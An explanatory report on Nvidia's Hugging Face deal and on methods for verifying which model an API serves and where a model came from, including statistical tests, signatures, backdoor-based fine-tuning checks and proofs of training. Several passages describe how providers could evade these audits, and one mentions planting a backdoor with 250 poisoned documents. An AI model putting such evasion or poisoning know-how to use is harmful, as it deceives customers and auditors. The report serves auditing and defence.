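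Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so competitors have reason to worry that it would favour models and services built for its own chips. Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and clouds, and never require developers to use Nvidia's hardware. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks the promises, lists four and notes that all except the promise not to require Nvidia hardware also appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator.

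Huang's announcement doesn't cover how the platform will rank models in search results, or whether Nvidia could see which models a competitor's engineers download or keep in private repositories. An owner could use search rankings or this information to favour its own products while keeping every promise on the list. On the other hand, Nvidia has the money and engineers to improve the platform's security. Huang includes this among the aims, but only under the general heading of safety and reliability.

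The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment, and is also in talks to take over or invest further in Reflection AI, which makes open models.

The promises became less certain for a while in November, when Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive. He had actively supported open models, and Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described doubts about Nvidia's strategy without him. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI in response. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and he returned on 1 December.

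As of 4 December the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Inside the Suits plans to judge the promises a year after completion by whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.

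## How can a customer check which model an API serves?

Someone who downloads a model can compare its hash with the supplier's, but an API customer receives only text. The provider may answer with a different model from the one the customer paid for, which researchers call model substitution. A provider can save money this way because a smaller model needs less hardware. It may also redirect requests when the advertised model is overloaded, or serve the wrong model by mistake because it set up its servers incorrectly.

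Let *P* describe how likely the advertised model is to give each possible answer to a prompt, and let *R* do the same for the substitute. If the provider sends a fraction *ε* of requests to the substitute, the customer's answers follow

*Q* = (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR*

An honest provider has *ε* = 0, and full substitution means *ε* = 1. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call partial substitution, where *ε* is between 0 and 1, dilution. At *ε* = 5%, 19 of every 20 answers are genuine, so a customer who reads only a few answers probably won't notice.

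Statistical tests on the returned text can often detect that a provider has substituted a different model, in many cases for less than a dollar. The tests are much weaker when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model. A provider that recognises the test questions can also evade detection by sending them to the advertised model.

### Differences between honest providers

Two honest providers with the same weights can give different answers. One may use a higher temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. Providers also add their own system prompts, penalise repeated words, quantize the weights and run different software. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to services offering two open-weight models, set to always pick the most likely next token. The outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers'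 own copies.

A comparison with a single reference run can't separate these differences from substitution, because it only tests whether *P* and *Q* differ, and a new temperature makes them differ just as a new model does. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one open-weight model across several providers and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of providers apart, which they attribute to quantization and software. A fair test has to allow for a range of ordinary settings and report a substitution only when none of them explains the answers, but it misses more substitutions as that range widens.

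Quantization is a borderline case of model substitution. If a provider states the precision at which it runs a model, the customer gets what they ordered. Cai and colleagues count undisclosed quantization as substitution, while other researchers accept some quantized versions as normal service.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They send the same prompts to both several times and measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. They then compute

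*D* = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source agree in 12 positions on average, but an API answer and a trusted answer agree in only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether this could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

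With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of a model. It always detected when one model was replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one Llama model from one provider, and accepted models served at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Testing even the most expensive endpoint cost less than a dollar per set of prompts. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The company didn't learn of the study until it was published.

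A provider can fail the test without having used another model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the answers from Perplexity's version also varied less than the original's, which is what a lower temperature would produce.

### How many requests does a test need?

Suppose a provider replaces 5% of answers, and a test prompt exposes the substitute every time without ever raising a false alarm. The chance of missing the substitute in *m* requests is 0.95ᵐ. For a 95% chance of catching it,

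0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

and 59 requests are enough.

Real prompts are less revealing. Let *q* be the share of the substitute's answers that look suspicious, and *a* the share of the advertised model's own answers that look suspicious by chance. If *a* is just 1%, at least one of 59 honest answers will look suspicious about 45% of the time. The auditor therefore has to wait for several suspicious answers before raising an alarm, which takes more requests. For the same 5% substitution, a 95% chance of detection and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the numbers are:

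| Suspicious answers from the substitute (*q*) | Suspicious answers from the advertised model (*a*) | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 59 |
| 30% | 0% | 199 |
| 100% | 1% | 128 |
| 30% | 1% | More than 800 |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin show how the number of requests needed grows as *ε* shrinks. Halving *ε* roughly doubles the number if the substitute often gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives, and roughly quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap heavily. These calculations also assume that the provider chooses at random which requests go to the substitute. If it substitutes only at busy times, a test run at quiet times will miss it.

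Their own test, IRIS, uses requests for random numbers, such as a string of eight digits. Language models are poor at generating these, and each one favours certain digits and sequences. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes. A program turns each answer into 179 statistics, such as how often each digit occurs, and a classifier learns which models produce which patterns. The classifier then marks any API answers that are untypical of the advertised model.

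The share of marked answers, *f*, also gives an estimate of *ε*. Since *f* should equal (1 − *ε*)*a* + *εq*,

*ε* = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

If 20% of the API's answers are suspicious, with *a* = 2% and *q* = 62%, then *ε* is 30%. An auditor who has no samples from the substitute doesn't know *q*, but *q* can't exceed 100%, so *ε* is at least 18%.

The researchers tried this on 17 models by mixing real answers from two models at a time. With 80 requests and *ε* = 30%, they detected the mixture in 85% of cases on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. Their estimates of *ε* were typically off by about four percentage points. The 85% covers only 218 of the 272 pairs. The other 54 were too hard to separate reliably, and they include closely related models, which a provider might well choose as an inconspicuous substitute.

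IRIS doesn't need the weights, so customers can also use it on closed models if they can buy trusted answers directly from the developer.

### Scoring answers with the public weights

If the advertised model is open-weight, the auditor can run it and measure how improbable each of the API's answers is under that model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to distinguish substitution from ordinary changes in settings. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more improbable, while partial substitution adds a few very improbable ones.

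For each token in an answer, the auditor computes the surprise *s*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the public model gives that token. The model's probabilities also determine the expected surprise *H* and its variance *σ*². The score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

The auditor then looks for the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Answers that still score above 3 count as suspicious. To set a limit on suspicious answers, the auditor runs the public model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and chooses a number that at least 95% of honest batches stay within under every configuration. For 200 short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven.

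Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they judged honest from documentation and a short check, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When they left repetition and similar penalties out of the accepted settings, the rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. A customer who relied on this comparison could easily have accused the developer of not serving its own model.

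The chance of detection depends mostly on the substitute. The figures below are for short answers sold as Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Share of requests replaced | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
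| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Longer answers usually made detection easier. But when the researchers used long answers from the previous release on the developer's own platform, the test detected at most 7% of substitutions, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

They also adapted the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues to accept the same range of settings. The adapted test detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. It used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with ten did no better.

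One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed the test in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. A failure therefore means that the answers don't match any of the accepted settings, and the customer still has to ask the provider what it changed. A test with 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. It requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it to check GPT or Claude.

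### How a provider can evade a test

Cai and colleagues examined several audits from the point of view of a provider that wants to pass them.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who made it | Text | A system prompt can make the model give a false name, and true answers rarely reveal its size or precision |
| Classifying the writing style | Text and samples from both models | It does no better than guessing on quantized copies |
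| Two-sample test | Text and trusted samples | It does no better than chance when a quantized copy gives 20% of the answers |
| Benchmark scores | Text | Quantized copies score almost the same, and a provider can send known test questions to the real model |
| Comparing token probabilities | The weights, and probabilities from the API | The provider can withhold the probabilities |

A quantized model may be hard to detect from its benchmark scores. A quantized Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 78.2% for the original. Token probabilities are much more sensitive than these scores to changes in the weights, although software and hardware also affect them. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers examined did not supply token probabilities.

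Test prompts, like benchmark questions, can fail if the provider recognises them. For example, a provider could spot a customer who sends 80 requests for random digits and serve that customer the real model. API-TAIL's prompts are harder to tell apart from normal use because they are ordinary conversations, programming tasks and mathematics. Customers can also mix test prompts with their own requests.

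### How often do real providers deviate?

Undisclosed changes were common among the nine hosting companies that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024. Only two explained any optimisation that changes the output. Fireworks AI said it reuses stored answers for similar requests, and Together said it quantizes models.

More recently, in 2026, Mei and colleagues examined 37 endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Eight served weights stored in about four bits each, six ignored the customer's requested temperature, and two added their own system prompt, according to their providers. Some did more than one of these. All three practices can change the answers, but none amounts to selling a different model.

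The evidence of substitution is stronger for shadow APIs, resellers that offer access to closed models without the developer's regional restrictions, often at a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three popular services. The tests used a fingerprinting tool that compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

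In a controlled test, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest cases would produce fewer than one false match on average. But four of the 11 matches were to a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. Saving money can't explain those four matches. The tool may confuse closely related models, or the resellers may route requests carelessly.

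Accuracy was an unreliable guide to which model was answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each reseller, although the fingerprint matched the correct model all three times. The resellers may have changed the model's settings, or the fingerprint may be wrong. Either way, a clinic would get dangerous answers. Another reseller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was apparently served in place of GPT-4o mini and scored within two percentage points of it on a set of difficult science questions.

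Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not ask the resellers for explanations, because contacting them might have prompted a change in the service. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the researchers finished. We can infer little from these results about a large cloud company with a contract and a reputation to protect.

### Checking hosted fine-tuning

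Customers who pay for fine-tuning have more to check, because the provider could start from a cheaper base model, skip some of the training or change the finished model later. They can test the provider's unmodified base model before training. After training, comparing the model with the base is much less useful, because training is supposed to change the answers.

In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024) propose that customers plant a harmless backdoor in their own training data. The customer adds a secret phrase to the end of some prompts and an unusual sentence, the signature, to the start of the corresponding answers. These examples make up less than 1% of the data. After training, the customer sends about ten prompts with the phrase and checks whether the answers begin with the signature. A model that wasn't trained on the customer's data would almost never produce it.

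The paper reports probabilities of around 10⁻⁴⁰ that a provider could pass by guessing, but these are too low because all ten answers use the same signature. A provider that guessed it once would pass every time. If a provider has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the signature, its chance of passing is also one in 10,000, which is still reassuring. The chance would be 10⁻⁴⁰ only if each answer required an independent guess.

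More seriously, passing the test shows very little about how the model was trained. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that vTune catches only a provider that skips fine-tuning altogether. A provider that trained a cheaper base model or used half of the data would probably still pass, and one that spotted the planted examples could train on those alone. Failing isn't conclusive either, because an honestly trained model might not learn the signature.

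A customer can detect silent updates by saving a set of answers on the day the model is delivered and later comparing new answers with them, using Gao and colleagues' test. A difference shows that something has changed, but the change could be in the weights, the precision or the software.

A provider willing to open its records can offer better evidence. In *ReplayAudit* by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), the provider commits to a hash of every training step before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. The auditor then reruns those steps from saved copies of the model and compares the results. If the provider used the wrong base model throughout, repeating a single step should expose it. A few false steps are harder to find. If five of 200 steps are false, checking ten random steps has only a 22.8% chance of including one, and a 90% chance would require checking 74 steps.

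Xia and colleagues also tried choosing steps with unusual training records. This cut the time needed to find altered learning rates by 49% and 67% in two tests, but in another test, finding skipped steps took 38% longer because they seldom looked unusual. The auditor also needs the model, the saved copies and the training data, which the supplier of a closed model is unlikely to hand over.

### What a cooperative provider could prove

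A customer can check a closed model without seeing its weights if the model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects data and software even from the machine's operator. The chip signs a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares this with a published hash. If the hashes match and the customer's connection ends inside the protected area, the answer came from that exact model. A substitute that gave identical answers would still have a different hash.

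Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, it reduced the number of tokens per second by 15%. Many services could accept these slowdowns, but the largest models are harder to protect because they run on many chips at once. Jin and colleagues therefore propose that the provider run the model on ordinary chips and save hashes of its intermediate results. A protected processor later recomputes small, randomly chosen parts of an answer or a fine-tuning run. The check has to tolerate small rounding differences, and attackers have exploited such a tolerance in an earlier scheme for checking training.

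Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves that it computed an answer with weights that match a published hash, without revealing anything else about them. Jin and colleagues cite proving times of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights, so a 200-token answer could take up to 50 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies similar proofs to training.

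Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, suggest a lighter method for models that display a summary of their reasoning. An auditor trains each model to use a secret list of words slightly more often in its summaries, then counts those words in the summaries that customers receive. But the test verifies only which model wrote the summary, so a provider could pass it by having the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

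Even a perfect proof shows only which weights produced an answer. It can't rule out a backdoor in those weights or show that a model sold as new is a renamed copy of someone else's. If the check doesn't cover the system prompt and the filters, the provider can still alter the answers without changing the model.

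## Can a model's origin be tested or proved?

People who ask where a model came from may want to know whether the file is the one the supplier issued, whether somebody derived the model from another one, or whether the supplier trained it on the stated data by the stated procedure. Checking the file with a digital signature takes almost no effort. Statistical tests can often detect derivation if the tester has the weights or can send enough prompts. The training claim is the hardest to check, and for large models this still requires trusting the supplier or the maker of its chips.

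### Signing the files

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign all of a model's files together. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the supplier's software computes a hash of every file, writes the hashes into a list, and signs the list with a private key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a hash with the file's path. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

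The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the hashes with those in the list, and checks the list's signature with the supplier's public key. It should do this before loading any of the files, because loading a pickle file can run code.

Suppliers can manage their own signing keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. The supplier logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties the account to a temporary key. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. Suppliers who watch the log can notice signatures they didn't make, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*.

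The user must know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows commands in which the person verifying a model has to enter the signer's identity. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. Verification would have failed only for a user who required the signer to be OpenAI.

Employees of Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer wrote the OpenSSF announcement, and HiddenLayer names Nvidia's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as hubs that are adopting the standard. Signing is voluntary, and a signature helps only if somebody checks it. The common loading patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found don't include this check.

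Many people download models that someone other than the supplier has converted. They can't verify these with the original supplier's signature, because quantizing a model changes its weights. Whoever made the GGUF version can sign it, but that signature shows only who did the conversion.

A valid signature also doesn't show what the weights do. A supplier can sign a model in which it hid a backdoor, or one that it unknowingly trained on poisoned text. The signature does make it harder for the supplier to deny that it issued the file.

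### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, training datasets, base models and software, according to a developer who posts on GitHub as ralphbean. The developer distinguishes it from the model's signature, which helps verify who issued the files and that they are intact, and from a build record, which describes how the model was made.

A supplier can also sign the bill, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but its contents may still be false. If Cursor had issued a signed bill for Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5, the signature would still have passed every check. A truthful bill is most useful when somebody finds a fault in a base model, because a company can search its bills for every product that contains that model.

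The OpenSSF format does not yet cover most of this. In 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources, model version and hardware among the details they hoped to add. ralphbean also asks whether the model's signature should include hashes of the other documents, which would let a user notice when one was missing.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If a supplier doesn't say which base model it used, or lies about it, an outsider can look for traces of the base in the supplier's model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) try to reject the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. The tester needs the weights of both models but none of the training data.

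The method relies on the order of a network's hidden units, the parts of a layer that each compute one number. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Models that two suppliers train from separate random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning changes each unit slightly but keeps its position.

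The tester therefore pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. In related models, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If *d* is the difference in position within a pair and *h* is the number of units, the rank correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

The value of *r* is 1 when all the positions match and close to 0 when the pairing is random. With only ten units, all the positions would match by chance once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The tester converts each layer's *r* into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent.

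Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The test did not falsely link two models that the team trained on the same data from different random weights. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

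Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues adapted the test to resist this in models with a common type of layer, where two matrices feed the same units. Anyone who shuffles one matrix must shuffle the other in the same way to preserve the output, so the tester matches each matrix separately between the two models and checks whether the matchings agree. This version also works on models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still detected the relationship when Zhu's team retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, although its results looked like valid p-values on the 141 independent pairs.

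A tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third. The null hypothesis concerns only the starting weights, so a model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as independent.

### Comparing answers

A tester who can only query the suspect model has to compare its answers with those of the alleged parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same random prompts and counts how often they give the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models. It reports derivation only if the suspect agrees with the alleged parent statistically significantly more often than with every control.

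Suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%. The difference in standard errors is

*z* = (0.45 − 0.38) / √(2 × 0.415 × 0.585 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

where 0.415 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

With 3,000 prompts, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90% on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. On the more varied of the two test collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because the null hypothesis is about similarity rather than ancestry, so with enough prompts the test also flags models that are alike for other reasons, such as two medical models trained on the same articles. The choice of controls had an even larger effect. With four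 controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether a suspect model derives from a source model by looking for shared mistakes. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base on 39 of the 40 questions, while a small model from the separate Qwen3 series did so on 10. The test requires the source model's token probabilities, but only text from the suspect model.

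The 770 test pairs included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models. With false alarms allowed on 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the method of Nikolić and colleagues. Much of that gap came from chat templates, which change how a model phrases its answers. Without templates, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%.

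A company that screened 10,000 unrelated models with this threshold would wrongly suspect about 100 of them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against accusing anyone on the basis of a score alone. They also did not test the method against a cheat who knows how it works. Since the questions come from a public exam collection, such a person could train the model to answer them differently.

### Using the order of the training data

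Any test that compares models' answers can give the wrong result if the models were trained on similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this problem by using the order in which a model was trained on its data. Language models retain recent examples slightly better than old ones, so a model and its descendants tend to give higher probabilities to text from late in the training run. Suppliers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model trained on exactly the same text would have been given it in a different order.

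The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the supplier's shuffled training run. To test it, the supplier computes the rank correlation between each training example's position in the run and the probability the suspect gives that example. The supplier needs the training data in the order used for training and the suspect's token probabilities, which it can estimate from the suspect's text if necessary.

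The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With *n* examples, chance produces correlations of about 1/√*n*. A real correlation of 0.01 is therefore hard to distinguish from chance with 10,000 examples, but with a million it is ten times as large as the correlations chance produces.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the models that were hardest to detect had lost much of their base's ability to predict ordinary text, so escaping detection would have meant having a much worse model. Long further training weakened the signal but did not erase it. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the stretch that the team tested, and its p-value was still below 10⁻⁴, although reaching that level took 256 million tokens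 of queries.

The test is much harder if the supplier has only text that somebody published. The test then needs several hundred thousand tokens, or the supplier must retrain copies of its model on reshuffled data. Few suppliers will show an outside tester their data in order, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Pruning, merging and distillation

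Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, and merging, which combines the weights of several models, change the weights more than fine-tuning does. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one older weight-based measure showed almost no similarity between Llama 2 and its pruned versions, and another fell below 0.58, where 1 means identical. Other measures are more reliable on such models. *SELF* (2025) still recognised pruned versions of Llama 2 and a merged model, EvoLLM-jp-7B.

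In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers and inherits none of its weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) therefore treats identifying the teacher as a separate problem from tracing the weights. A student may be openly built on one supplier's base model but have learned its skills from another supplier's model.

A supplier can make it easier to detect whether another model was trained on its model's answers by adding a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that is too faint for readers to notice. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that a student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked solutions to mathematics problems picked up the preference strongly enough for a statistical test to find it. The student was about as accurate as one trained on unmarked solutions. Watermarks can't help with answers collected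 before the supplier introduced them.

The preliminary study *Poster* (2026) proposes an audit that uses the teacher's logs, but the teacher's owner must first work out which logged queries came from the suspect. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for image models that needs only the student's weights and access to the teacher's API.

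### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was serious because Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build an independent Korean model, and the government was about to eliminate one team.

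Ko compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. He used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. He found a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day at a briefing for industry and government, reported by the Korean news site Digital Today. He presented training logs and checkpoints. He said that LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model and that independent models normally have high cosine similarity in those weights. He also said that Solar's tokenizer shares only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share over 70%.

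Kim was right about the cosine. Take the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9), which follow opposite patterns. Their cosine similarity is

(0.99 + 1 + 0.99) / (0.81 + 1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.99

because all the numbers are positive and close to 1. Subtracting the average from each list first gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and their correlation is −1.

Sionic AI later repeated its analysis in this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. GLM and INTELLECT-3, which does derive from GLM, have a correlation of about 1.0. Microsoft's independent Phi model has a raw similarity of about 0.99 to both Solar and GLM, but a correlation of only 0.02. A comparison with one unrelated model would have exposed the mistake before Ko published his claim.

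The dispute ended within days. Sionic AI withdrew its evidence but did not conclude that Solar was independent, because it considers LayerNorm weights insufficient to prove or disprove it. Upstage's logs and checkpoints are better evidence of independence, if they are genuine.

### Marks in the training data

Before publishing her pictures, a photographer can prepare a test for whether a supplier trains a model on them. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes blending a faint, unusual pattern into some of the images. A classifier trained on them learns to associate the pattern with the label the supplier gave her pictures. This resembles a backdoor, but the pattern only slightly shifts the classifier's probabilities and doesn't normally change its answer.

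Let *t* be the pattern and *y* the label. She takes other images *x*, queries the model with and without the pattern, and averages

*P*(*y* | *x* + *t*) − *P*(*y* | *x*)

The null hypothesis is that the pattern makes no difference to the probability of *y*. If the pattern consistently raises it, she has evidence that the supplier trained on her marked pictures. She needs the model's probabilities and a small set of similar images, but not the weights or the training data.

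Wenger and colleagues detected such marks with 97% accuracy in a model trained on ImageNet and 89% in one trained through Google's Vertex AI service. They could tell apart up to 215 marks from different people in a single face recognition model. When the marks were physical objects in the photographs, they detected them with up to 95% accuracy.

The method can't detect the use of pictures that she published unmarked. It also tests for the label that the supplier attached to her images, so it may fail if a product's maker has replaced the network's head, even if the extractor was trained on her pictures.

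The order-based test of Kuditipudi and colleagues can check a supplier's account of its training data. It gave strong evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works, had trained on the wrong dataset. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the data it had memorized matched the order of the version with duplicates. The error was discovered only because the project had published both datasets in order.

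### Checking the record of a training run

Upstage could defend itself because it had kept records. Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, turns such records into a formal test. The supplier has to store many checkpoints, and an auditor has to repeat some of the training steps from them and compare the results. The original experiments used image networks, the larger of which had about 25 million weights. ReplayAudit later applied the idea to hosted fine-tuning.

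Attackers can exploit the small rounding differences that the auditor has to tolerate. In 2022 Zhang, Liu and colleagues started from a finished model, fabricated a series of checkpoints leading up to it, and altered the training examples slightly until each step passed the check. This took less computation than honest training. A year later, a group that included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which describes attacks that need even less computation.

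Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their scheme, the supplier gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints. The supplier must commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data, so that it can't later search for an order that makes a false record look right. The auditor then uses the same memorization effect as Kuditipudi and colleagues. Just after a stretch of training, a model should predict the examples from that stretch unusually well compared with similar text it hasn't seen. If the supplier trained on other data, this difference is missing.

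These checks caught all the proof-of-learning attacks known at the time and required far less computation than repeating the whole run. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The auditor needs access to the training data, which most commercial suppliers refuse to give. Because the memory check covers only examples in the transcript, it could easily miss a small undeclared addition, such as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

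### Proofs and protected chips

A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof of training to prove, without revealing its data, that it produced a model by applying the stated procedure to data with a published hash. Kaizen, a system described by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, did this for an image network with 10 million weights. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but generating it took at least 15 minutes for one training step on 16 images. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

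Fine-tuning is easier to prove when most of the weights stay frozen, as in LoRA. zkLoRA, a 2025 system for proving LoRA training, has been tested on Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a provider started from the right base model, but it would not cover how the base model was trained.

Trusted execution environments, the protected processors that can show which model an API serves, can also provide evidence of how a model was trained. The chip hashes the training program, the data and the starting weights, runs the program, and signs a statement that links these hashes to the finished model. The slowdown is much smaller than for a zero-knowledge proof, but Cai and colleagues measured it on a single chip running a model to answer questions. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and protecting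 that traffic adds overhead.

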